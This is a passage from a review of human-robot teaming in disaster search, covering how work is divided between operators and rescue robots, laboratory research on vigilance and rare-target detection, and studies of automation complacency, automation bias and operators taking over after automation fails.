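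A robot with a good map can sometimes drive itself out. After an operator had explored a building with the NIFTi robot, the robot climbed back down a curved staircase by itself, planning the route from its laser map and choosing flipper positions along the way. This is a promising way to recover a robot that has lost contact with its operator, but an aftershock may have blocked the route, and a robot that finds its own way back may wrap its tether around a column.

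*Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (Prem Maben, Jena and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated mission in which the operator makes nearly all of the decisions, including when to retreat. The operator spots a survivor on the video, drives the robot slowly towards them and turns on heat sensors to check for others. When debris appears ahead, the operator backs the robot away with the joystick. A drone is available, but the operator does not use it, to save time. The operator then uses the camera to judge the size and stability of the debris, decides that it is dangerous and steers around it.

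The researchers built this example to demonstrate a system for recording operators' decisions. It shows how a 2026 design divided the work, but they did not test whether software could have made the same judgements.

### Letting the operator change the division

The NIFTi team expected the best division of work to change during a mission. They required their planning software to share tasks with the operator, explain the robot's behaviour clearly, let the operator change the level of autonomy at any time, and choose goals that would gather the most information.

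The software models the robot's and the operator's activities, including which ones depend on others and how long they may take. For example, if the operator sees a shoe in a side passage while the robot is driving itself to a doorway, the operator can suspend the drive, steer into the passage by hand and look around. The software tracks these actions as part of the same plan, checks whether the remaining tasks still fit together and makes a new plan if they don't. The operator can also skip a task or insert a new one without taking over the driving.

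The police robot has a simpler choice of four levels of autonomy. At the highest level, the robot picks destinations and drives to them. At the second, the operator picks the destination and the robot finds the way. At the third, the operator selects a single action, such as opening a door, and at the lowest, the operator steers directly. The robot can request remote control when it finds a person or a chemical container, so either the robot or the operator can initiate a change of level, which is an example of mixed-initiative control.

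An adjustable design still needs good manual controls, because the operator falls back on them when the software fails. TRADR researchers tested video-game-style steering, which lets the operator look in one direction while the robot moves in another. KTH's *Game technology can make emergency robots easier to control* reports that 12 of 16 users at an Italian fire brigade preferred it. In a two-minute search, users found an average of 6 markers with it and 4.5 with ordinary tank-style steering, though the robot was no more autonomous.

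TRADR also had software that helped manage the team. With it, people and robots could make working agreements, which are explicit rules about who must do what and when. An agreement might require a robot to notify the operator when it finds a victim, but to delay less urgent messages while the operator is busy. Team members could accept or change these rules during a mission. In the 2017 evaluation, however, a human observer, rather than the robot, judged how busy the operator was and entered this into the system.

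Another part of the software suggested tasks when someone added a victim or a fire to the shared map, and the team leader decided whom to send. The software could also warn that a task was likely to fail, for example because smoke would disable a robot's laser scanner or because the battery was too low.

Keeping the task list up to date added to the team's work. People entered only 23% of tasks and updates by hand in one mission and 56% in another. The automatic updates did not work during the evaluation, but the researchers later estimated that software following the team's speech and the robots' sensors would have got 73% and 88% right. The firefighters said that automatic updates would save them effort but that mistakes in the list could cause dangerous confusion. Even if the list were 88% right, someone would still need to check it.

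When the NIFTi team helped assess damaged churches in Mirandola, it used only part of its system, mainly robot control, video and 3D mapping. Kruijff and colleagues report that the operators of both the ground robot and the drone were overloaded. The ground robot's operator could relax briefly between driving and observing, but the drone needed constant attention. Using only part of the system fits a rule that Kruijff, Colas and colleagues quote from earlier researchers, who named it after Robin Murphy. The rule is that robots in the field always fall short of their intended autonomy, and the people involved then find that they lack good ways to coordinate with the robots.

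### Missions that exist so that people can look

Operators still do most of their remaining jobs because software does them poorly, so better software could take those jobs over. Murphy and Jennifer Burke argued in 2008 that some jobs would remain. Murphy restates the argument in *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, saying that no advance in autonomy would eliminate the need for a human because many missions are meant to give people "real-time remote presence".

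After a robot finds a survivor, getting the person out takes ten hours on average, Murphy said in the 2025 interview. During that time, engineers need the robot's pictures to plan the rescue, and medical staff have to prepare for crush syndrome, in which suddenly removing the weight from a trapped person can cause fatal shock and kidney failure. An engineer may want to see a crack again from the left, and then look at the beam above it. A robot that drove perfectly would help with this, but the engineer would still need to examine the crack and the beam in its pictures.

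Several people often share the view from one robot. Murphy cites an experiment in which two responders with one robot were nine times better at finding a victim than one responder. *Emergency Management Systems and Algorithms* treats the need for two or even three people per robot as a major problem. But if a mission is meant to let specialists share the view, some of those people are the robot's intended users.

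The argument shows convincingly that someone has to look through the robot's cameras on these missions, but that person does not have to be the operator. An engineer could tell a capable robot to show the crack from the left, with nobody at the joystick. Some of the looking can also happen later, since a structural specialist could study a recording. Whether a mission requires remote presence also depends partly on what the commander asks for. A person has to look if the request is "let me see the basement", but software might one day be able to handle "tell me whether the basement stairs are intact".

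A drone can map a whole site by flying a planned pattern and taking photographs, without anyone steering it or watching the video. Murphy says a person still supervises these flights and is on call if something goes wrong, and gives examples from two disasters in 2018.

During the Kilauea eruption in Hawaii, a team had to fly one mapping mission three times because the drone had not recorded its pictures correctly on the first two flights. The team suspected that someone had set up the software or transferred the data incorrectly. The next day, another drone hovered and took no pictures because its altitude limit was still set for an earlier flight on the mainland. After Hurricane Michael in Florida, two crews accidentally gave their drones overlapping areas to map, and both drones entered the overlap at the same altitude. One crew noticed in time, changed altitude and abandoned its flight.

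In these cases, the drones needed people to catch errors, rather than to be present through the cameras, which was the reason Murphy and Burke gave. People had probably caused most of those errors. Software that checked the altitude setting before take-off, or compared the two crews' flight plans, could have prevented at least two of the problems. Better automation could therefore greatly reduce the person's role in mapping.

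In *Collaborative Multi-Robot Systems for Search and Rescue*, Peña Queralta, Taipalmaa and colleagues (2020) judged that robots could already search with full autonomy, though not rescue. They also noted that most results for rescue with several robots came from simulations or simplified settings. Until the robot finds someone, searching a void resembles mapping, because the team wants to know whether the void is empty. After a find, it becomes a remote presence mission, because the medic and the engineer both need to see inside. If the software misses the survivor, the search never reaches that second stage, and people may never look at the pictures.

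## Laboratory studies of attention during long watches

When software overlooks a survivor, the search depends on the operator noticing signs of that person on the screen without an alert. Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the Second World War, when British aircrews used radar to look for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. According to the US National Research Council's *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the radar observers had extensive training and strong reasons to stay alert, yet they missed more submarines as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

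### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth's experiments, published in 1948, used a task that resembled the radar watch. A pointer about 15 cm long moved around a blank white face, one step every second. Occasionally it made a double jump of two steps, which the participant had to report. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, or about one step in a hundred. The double jumps were easy to see for anyone looking for them, so the only difficulty was sustaining attention.

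Among people who watched for two hours without a break, detections fell by about 10% after the first half-hour, then more slowly over the remaining 90 minutes. Those who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered completely.

Mackworth also tried two ways of keeping people alert. One group had to listen for a telephone message during the watch. They did worse overall, but improved sharply after an hour, when the message came and urged them to try harder. Another group had a second display showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour, and Mackworth told them to expect more signals then. This made no difference. A team leader who tells an operator that the next room is the important one may therefore get less extra attention than expected, although a real briefing would also say why people might be there.

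Later experiments replicated the decline many times and showed that much of it happens early. The National Research Council estimates that the decline ends after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it occurring in the first 15. In demanding tasks, it can begin within five minutes.

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, plotted the results of 37 studies together. For stationary signals, such as a spot of light, the loss in detection was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. The loss was larger for moving signals, which he attributed to tired eyes. He also criticized the experimenters' methods. Few had properly measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began, and many averaged their results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hid the period of fastest change.

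### Seeing less or reporting less

Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons why people miss signals, which a count of misses can't do. Suppose an operator judges each picture by how much it looks like a person. Pictures of bare rubble vary in this respect, and so do pictures that show part of a victim. The two ranges overlap, because a bent pipe can look more like an arm than a dusty arm does. The operator reports any picture that falls above some cutoff.

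Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two ranges, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion, *c*, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them. A positive *c* means that the operator is reluctant to report. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate *H*, the share of victims reported, and the false alarm rate *F*, the share of empty pictures reported as victims:

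*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]*

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. An invented example shows how the two measures can move separately:

| Time in the watch | Hits | False alarms | *z(H)* | *z(F)* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 10% | 0.84 | −1.28 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Later | 60% | 3% | 0.25 | −1.88 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

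Later in a watch, the operator sees as well as at the start but reports fewer possible survivors. For example, the operator might report eight of ten visible survivors early on and six later, and may have looked straight at the other four and decided that each was probably debris. The same thing happens when a team makes its victim detection software stricter, except that nobody decided that the operator should be stricter.

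Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether sensitivity falls too. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the argument to two papers from that year. Broadbent and Gregory found that watchers only became more cautious, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a real loss of sensitivity. In 1979 Parasuraman proposed a way to reconcile such results, concluding that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the watcher has to compare each one with a remembered standard, as when judging whether a tone is slightly louder than usual. But in 1995 See and colleagues analyzed 138 experimental conditions and found sensitivity losses in most of them, including many with slower and simpler tasks.

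Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many of these losses were not real. People in watching experiments make very few false alarms, so when they become more cautious, their hits fall but their false alarms barely change. If hits drop from 80% to 60% while false alarms stay at 1%, the calculated *d′* falls from 3.2 to 2.6, even if the watcher has only become more cautious.

In one experiment, researchers had people watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. One group also saw occasional lures, the names of animals without four legs, which produced enough false alarms to measure a change. A comparison of responses to only the targets and lures showed that people had become more cautious but no less sensitive.

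Fraulini and colleagues (2017) disputed both the theory and the methods of Thomson and colleagues in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the earlier research, and see no good reason to dismiss sensitivity losses in every kind of watch. But they accept that too few false alarms can make sensitivity appear to fall. This makes the 1995 analysis much weaker evidence than its 138 conditions suggest.

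### Rival explanations

One explanation is that watching uses up a limited supply of mental resources faster than the brain can restore it. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews defended this view in 2008, arguing that watching is hard and stressful work even when it looks easy. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley write in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* that a watcher with fewer resources should become less sensitive. Depletion can explain why Mackworth's participants recovered after half an hour's rest. It less easily explains why the telephone message also improved performance, since the message gave participants no rest.

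Underload theories assume the opposite, that watching demands too little. A monotonous task does not hold people's attention, so they respond mindlessly or think about something else.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed a third account in 2015, called resource control. In their view, people have the same attentional resources throughout the watch but gradually lose control over how they use them. More of these resources go to thoughts unrelated to the task, either because control fails or because people choose to let their minds wander.

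Experiments with more complex tasks have produced conflicting results, so they do not settle whether overload or underload better explains the decline in performance. Jerison had people monitor three displays at once, and their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues used displays with 6 to 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, though people missed signals throughout. These results give no firm prediction for robot operators, who also have several displays to watch.

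Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe new experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind-wandering and the fall in performance. This fits a loss of control over attention better than a depletion of mental resources, although motivated people might also draw harder on whatever resources they have left.

Unlike these theories, an older idea directly explains why people become more cautious. People tend to report signals about as often as they expect them to occur, and at the start of a watch they expect too many. As they learn how rare the signals are, they report fewer. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 studies that strongly supported this. This is a problem for rescue work because an operator can become worse at reporting survivors by correctly learning that most voids are empty.

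Klein and Feltmate doubt that any one explanation will cover every case, and Lupiáñez and colleagues agree. Several of these causes can operate during the same watch.

### Measuring lapses

Standard signal detection theory assumes that the watcher is always paying some attention. During a lapse, the person pays no attention to the task, and any response is a guess. Lapses can look like a loss of sensitivity. Suppose the operator in the earlier example keeps the original cutoff but stops attending a quarter of the time and reports nothing during those lapses. Hits fall from 80% to 60%, as before, but false alarms fall only to 7.5%. The formula then gives a *d′* of 1.7 instead of 2.1, although the operator sees as well as before when paying attention.

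To separate these causes, researchers vary the strength of the signal and plot how often people report it at each strength, which gives an S-shaped curve. The curve shifts towards stronger signals if people become more cautious, and becomes less steep if they lose sensitivity. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because a person who is not attending misses even obvious signals. In a rubble search, a cautious operator would mainly miss doubtful shapes, such as dusty fingertips, while an operator having a lapse could miss a clearly visible face.

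McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, used this method with 99 young adults. Between the start and end of the task, people became more cautious, lapsed more often and lost some sensitivity.

Later studies confirmed the change in caution and the lapses, but most did not confirm the loss of sensitivity. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2023), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, reanalysed data from 553 people who had done a different task and found no clear change in sensitivity. They suggested that McCarley and Yamani's participants could still see as well as ever but had gradually forgotten the standard they were comparing signals with.

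McCarley then tested the question with a larger group. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley, Gyles and colleagues, 2026), 356 people watched pairs of small marks in flickering visual noise, 40 pairs a minute, and reported when the marks were unusually far apart. The researchers chose the speed and the noise to encourage a loss of sensitivity, but found decisive evidence against such a loss. Participants did become more cautious and lapsed more often. The researchers also traced an apparent sensitivity loss in an earlier study to an unsuitable statistical model.

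Some results still suggest that sensitivity falls during a watch. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) reports a large fall in *d′*, a measure of sensitivity, over an 18-minute task, and a smaller one when people received feedback. But the researchers calculated *d′* from hits and false alarms, which cannot separate lost sensitivity from lapses. *Measures and interpretations of vigilance performance* challenges the usual account of response bias, using a method that avoids the technical assumptions of signal detection theory. Its results suggest that watchers do not favour either response, even when signals are rare.

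On balance, recent studies suggest that people miss more signals as a watch goes on usually because they become more cautious about reporting them and their attention lapses more often, though in some tasks they may also lose sensitivity. This especially weakens the depletion theory, which predicts a loss of sensitivity.

The size of the effect also depends on the task. Gyles and colleagues had people judge sets of three-digit readings, which is closer to reading a gas display than to looking for a hand. Lapses increased from the first four minutes to the last four, but people's estimates also became more precise, and their overall performance changed little.

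### Rare targets

The experiments above compare the end of a watch with its beginning, while others compare rare targets with common ones. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often an image contained one. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

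Operators are therefore more likely to miss a survivor who appears among hundreds of empty pictures than an equally visible dummy in an exercise where every second room holds one. An operator's score in such an exercise could greatly overestimate how well they would do in a real search.

Researchers have since found the effect with letters, simple lines, moving images, medical scans and road hazards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites experiments showing that it also affects trained radiologists and US airport screeners, and describes it as stubborn. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) puts miss rates for untrained people at 40% or more in some experiments where at most one image in ten contained a target. It also cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners at work, but without a comparison with common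 targets, that figure doesn't show how many targets they missed because the targets were rare.

One likely reason people miss rare targets is the same caution that develops during a long watch, since people who rarely see a target need more evidence before they report one. Mind-wandering may matter more. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked mind-wandering in 60 people as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that it was the main reason people missed the rarer targets. It is uncertain whether this also holds for targets as rare as those in cancer screening, where Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) put the rate well below 1% in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

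### From the laboratory to the rubble

A rubble search may hold attention better than Mackworth's task, because operators usually steer the robot, talk to teammates and know that someone's life may depend on them. But the wartime radar observers were also motivated, and they still missed submarines. The National Research Council says that people are especially poor at watching for rare signals after disrupted sleep, which is common during a disaster response.

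A short search gives only partial protection. If an operator spends ten minutes on one void, the search may end before most of the usual decline happens. But demanding tasks can produce a decline within that time, and an operator who goes straight on to the next void has not had a break. The low-prevalence effect depends on how rarely the person finds a target, not on the length of the watch, and the operator may never have found a living person with a robot.

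Training might offset some of this. The National Research Council describes several experiments in which people who had practised with frequent signals later did better than people who had practised with rare ones, even when signals had become rare for both groups. Exercises with many dummies could therefore be good preparation even if their scores are misleading. The experiments don't show whether the benefit would last through months of real searches without a find.

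The moving camera makes the laboratory results harder to apply. Teichner excluded studies in which people searched freely for a target, and in most experiments on long watches, participants know what the signal looks like and roughly where it will appear. But a survivor may be anywhere in the camera picture, with only a sleeve visible. Uncertainty about where a signal will appear lowers detection and draws people's attention to the most likely places, so an operator might watch the floor and miss a hand above a beam.

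In one experiment cited by the National Research Council, people detected more signals the longer each stayed visible, up to about four seconds. A robot moving at half a metre per second passes a gap half a metre wide in one second. An operator who is steering can stop or back up for another look, which Mackworth's participants could not do. When the robot drives itself, the operator must notice the gap in time to interrupt the robot.

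Because of these differences, the 10% fall and the 30% miss rate do not apply directly to a rubble search. Mackworth's participants had a signal to report every couple of minutes, while a robot operator may go days without one. The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over than their size. The experiments give good reason to expect operators to miss some visible survivors, and to miss a larger share when finds are rare. An operator who hands the steering to the robot spends more of the time just watching, as Mackworth's participants did, and may check less carefully because the robot is usually right.

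## Laboratory studies of people monitoring automated systems

Mackworth's participants looked for the signal themselves. When a robot drives itself and flags possible victims, the operator instead checks the robot's work, which is usually good, and may have to take over when it isn't. Much of the early research on this kind of monitoring came from process plants and aircraft, where automatic controllers had replaced most manual control.

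### What automation leaves to the operator

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation removes the easy parts of an operator's job and can make the hard parts harder. Designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator an often arbitrary collection of tasks that they could not work out how to automate. The operator watches the machine and takes over when it fails. Many later experimenters set out to test this argument.

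Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. In process plants, an experienced operator moves the output to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent months watching may perform like a beginner. The operator also takes over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. For example, a search robot might drive itself along clear corridors all week, and then the operator has to steer it out manually from under a tilted slab.

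Operators also need knowledge to take over from an automated system. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on skills their operators had gained under manual control, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. A rescue team could have the same problem if its newest members have only driven robots that steer around obstacles for them.

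Even a skilled operator needs to know the current state of the system. Operators who ran plants manually would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly doesn't have that time. The operator of a stuck robot, for example, needs to know which way it is facing and where its tether runs before trying to move it.

Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching effectively for much more than half an hour when very little happens, and she called monitoring for unlikely faults humanly impossible. "Impossible" is too strong, since Mackworth's participants still detected most signals after two hours.

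Her other objection to monitoring is that if a plant installed a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than a person, even an alert operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. This fits route planning, where an operator can see that a path looks sensible but cannot repeat the calculation. It fits victim detection less well, because a person may be better than the software at recognising a hand, and the difficulty is instead the number of pictures to check.

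Bainbridge found problems with the obvious remedies too. An alarm can detect faults, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator, though unforeseen faults can't be simulated.

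She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until the fault is beyond control. For example, a robot might keep correcting its steering as one of its tracks works loose, so the operator would see it driving straight until the track came off.

Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument to human factors specialists. It says that they tend to treat variation in how people work as a fault to remove, although their own procedures and automation would seldom work without it. An operator who overrules the exploration software to look beside a crushed bed is an example of useful variation.

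### Watching a system that stays the same

Bainbridge relied mostly on reasoning and industrial examples. Ten years later, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured how well people catch an automated system's failures while doing other work.

Forty people each did four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They kept the aircraft on track by hand and managed its fuel. An automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and the participants had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability, defined as the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed low or stayed high throughout for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

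After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability kept changing. The researchers described this as the first empirical evidence that automation complacency, or checking an automated system too little because it usually works, affects performance.

A likely explanation is that people form an opinion of a steady system early on and then turn their attention to the tasks they have to do manually. When a system's performance changes every ten minutes, that opinion is soon out of date, so they have a reason to keep checking.

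The researchers also had people monitor the automation with no other task. They then detected failures very efficiently, and changes in the automation's reliability made no difference. People could evidently see the failures when they looked, so in the busier condition they were probably looking at something else. This distinguishes complacency from the vigilance decrement, which develops in people who only watch.

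The busier condition is closer to a rubble search, where watching is only one of the operator's jobs. The experiment offers no practical remedy, because a victim detector made to alternate between good and bad performance would miss more people during the bad periods. Bainbridge had already warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

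### Complacency and automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed later research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also discussed automation bias, the tendency to rely on a decision aid instead of one's own checking and judgement.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the aid gave no alert, as when an operator passes over a visible sleeve because the software has not marked it. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice, as when an operator confirms a warm pipe as an arm because the software has drawn a box around it.

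Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that attention plays a central part in both complacency and automation bias. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. A search team manager who looks at the same marked picture as the operator may therefore not provide an independent check, since both could see the box around the pipe and miss the sleeve beside it.

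### When it makes sense to check less

Checking a reliable system less often can be reasonable, because the operator's time is limited and reviewing images the software has marked as empty leaves less time for other voids.

A simple rule can separate complacency from a reasonable choice. Let *m* be the share of voids reported empty in which the software has overlooked a survivor, and *h* the chance that the operator would recognise that survivor in the pictures. Let *s* be the chance of finding someone by spending the same time on another void. If every find is equally valuable, checking is the better use of time when

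*m × h > s*

Suppose it takes ten minutes to look through the pictures from one void, *s* is 5%, and the operator would recognise 80% of the survivors the software had overlooked. If the software has overlooked someone in 10% of the voids it reports empty, checking one has an 8% chance of finding a person. That is above *s*, so the operator should check. If the software has overlooked someone in only 2% of them, the chance is 1.6%, and the operator should move on. Moving on will sometimes leave a survivor behind, but the operator has not been complacent. It would be complacent to move on when the software overlooks someone in 10% of these voids, because it has seemed fine so far.

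To tell whether a missed failure shows complacency, a researcher therefore has to work out how often the person should have checked the automation, given the other tasks and how much each task was worth.

The 1993 experiment partly meets this requirement. If people had matched their checking to how often the routine failed, those with a constantly unreliable routine should have watched it closely. Yet the researchers reported worse detection for constant reliability in general, which covers both the low and the high level, than for changing reliability. Checking a changing system more often makes some sense, because its current state is uncertain. But participants still had to catch individual failures, however predictable the failure rate. The gap in detection is hard to defend as good judgement unless tracking and fuel management mattered much more than monitoring.

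In a real search, nobody knows how often the software misses survivors, because there is usually no sign that someone was overlooked. An operator who has seen it raise only a few false alarms at disaster sites may conclude that it rarely misses anyone, despite having almost no evidence about its misses.

Researchers often measure where people look rather than what they miss. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, set out to pool studies of drivers whose cars did part of the driving. Earlier studies disagreed about whether the automation changed drivers' workload or where they looked, though some had recorded a marked increase in glances away from the road. Such measures can show that attention has moved, but a driver who looks away on an empty road may miss nothing. Similarly, recording how long a robot operator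 looks at each picture would not show how many survivors the operator missed.

### Taking over after a failure

After noticing a failure, the operator may have to do the task by hand, and the out-of-the-loop problem can make that takeover slow or poor.

In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had participants do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach decisions. They varied how much control participants kept, then made the expert system fail and measured how long participants took to decide without it.

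People with poor situation awareness took longer to recover. How much awareness they lost depended on how much control they had kept. The middle levels of automation preserved awareness and the ability to recover better than the highest, but reported workload did not differ between the levels.

Endsley and Kiris considered several causes, including complacency, poorer feedback and fading skills, and concluded that the most likely one was a shift from active to passive processing. People have to take in their surroundings to work out a route, but they can watch a computer choose one without building the same understanding. For example, an operator who has picked the way through three rooms will probably know that the second had a cracked column, while one who watched the robot pick the way may have seen the column on the screen and not remember it.

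How much a slow takeover matters depends on whether the robot can safely wait. Bainbridge made this distinction for industrial plants, where a person can take over if the process will stay safe for several minutes, but a failure that develops within seconds needs an automatic response. A robot that has stopped on a sound floor can wait while the operator studies the map, but if the floor is sagging, even a well-informed operator may take over too late.

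In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley calls the general problem the automation conundrum. As a system becomes more automated and more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to know what they need to and be able to take over. For a search robot, this would mean that with better driving software, operators have to take over less often but find it harder when they do. A single experiment on navigation cannot show whether the team would be better off, because that depends on the size of both effects.

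The experiments do not all agree. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), people tended to have better situation awareness at the more automated levels, and they reported more workload.

### Pooling 18 experiments

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), describe a 2014 meta-analysis in which they pooled 18 experiments to look for an overall pattern. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation (DOA). A system has a higher degree of automation if it takes over later stages of a task, such as choosing an action, or does more within a stage.

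The lumberjack effect is a predicted trade-off in which more automation should improve performance while the automation works and worsen performance when it fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares working automation to a standing tree.

Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the researchers used rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and again by each result, counting two systems as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. If there are no ties,

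*τ = (C − D) / (C + D)*

where *C* is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. Suppose an experiment compares low, medium and high automation, which makes three pairs. If people recover best with low automation and worst with high, all three pairs are in opposite orders and τ is −1. If one of the pairs is in the same order instead, τ is −0.33.

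The averages across experiments went in the expected directions:

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit during normal operation is the clearest result, and the others are weaker and less consistent. Only five of the nine experiments on breakdowns found that recovery got worse with more automation, and five of the eleven on situation awareness found a loss. Tau uses only rankings, so a rescue team cannot use these figures to estimate how many seconds slower an operator would be.

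Situation awareness fell most steeply in a simulation by Li, Wickens and colleagues in which people controlled a robot arm. Routine performance also improved the most in that experiment, and workload fell the most. Controlling a simulated robot arm differs greatly from operating a robot in rubble, but in both tasks a person judges positions and clearances through a display.

The researchers then found that the losses grow at the boundary between two stages of the four-stage model, analysing information and choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared automation on either side of this boundary, the average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown.

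On a search robot, software that marks loose slabs on the map is on the safer side of this boundary, but software that also chooses the route around them is not. The researchers' explanation, similar to that of Endsley and Kiris, is that choosing actions keeps operators' awareness up to date, and they lose this benefit when they no longer have to choose. The researchers recommended that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from a failure is a serious concern.

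The −0.90 is much less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the Berlin research group to which two of the meta-analysts belonged. The boundary is plausible and agrees with the navigation experiment, but two experiments are not enough evidence for a designer to decide where to stop automating.

The meta-analysis also contradicts the view that a medium degree of automation is best. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* traces this view to Endsley and Kiris and describes it as an assumption that few studies had tested systematically. In the pooled results, each increase in automation seemed to bring both benefits and risks, with no medium degree that brought the benefits without the risks.

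In these experiments, the automation stopped completely and people had to resume the task by hand, as an operator would if a search robot halted and returned control. But when a victim detector misses someone, it keeps running and nobody takes over. The 1993 experiment on complacency is better evidence about that kind of failure, because its automated routine missed some malfunctions while it kept running.

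### Contrary results from nuclear control rooms

Most of the pooled experiments used students. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) re-examined four older studies in nuclear control-room simulators to see whether the trade-off also appears in complex work. One was an attempt to classify scenarios by level of automation, and the other three concern human performance.

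In a 2009 study, automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators supported it when something failed. The operators had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant, and the researchers expected them to fall out of the loop. The researchers judged that the operators were in the loop in 127 cases and probably out of it in 17. After experts examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected losses in performance had not occurred. But the experiment did not vary the level of automation, so it could not show whether the operators would have done better with a lower level.

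The other two studies, both from 2002, compared different degrees of automation in a computer system that guides operators through plant procedures. In the earlier one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but showed no effect on situation awareness, workload or performance after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning listed several reasons why the study might have missed an effect. Most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone rather than in crews, and they did not have to use the procedure system.

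*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports in full the later and stronger of the two experiments. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a simulator of the whole plant. Their situation awareness increased with more automation, whereas the lumberjack model predicts a decrease. Workload and performance after a failure also did not change as the model predicts.

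Jamieson and Skraaning also compared their two procedure experiments with four others in relatively complex work settings, including air traffic control and aircraft cockpits. Five of the six experiments measured situation awareness. In four of these, it did not vary with the degree of automation, and in the fifth, one of their own, it increased.

Wickens and colleagues welcomed a test with professionals but disputed what it showed. Their most serious objection was that the nuclear experiment tested a fault in the plant, where a valve in the pressure relief system failed to close while the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, such as a procedure system that recommends a wrong step. When the support system works, more automation could well help people deal with a broken valve.

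They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which had crews rate how important various plant readings were. A person can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. Similarly, an operator in a rubble search could know that the tilt reading matters without knowing that the robot is leaning at 30 degrees.

The experiment also had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure. Only eight crews worked in each condition, which may have been too few to reveal some effects. The small sample is a poor explanation for the increase in situation awareness, although that result was only just statistically significant.

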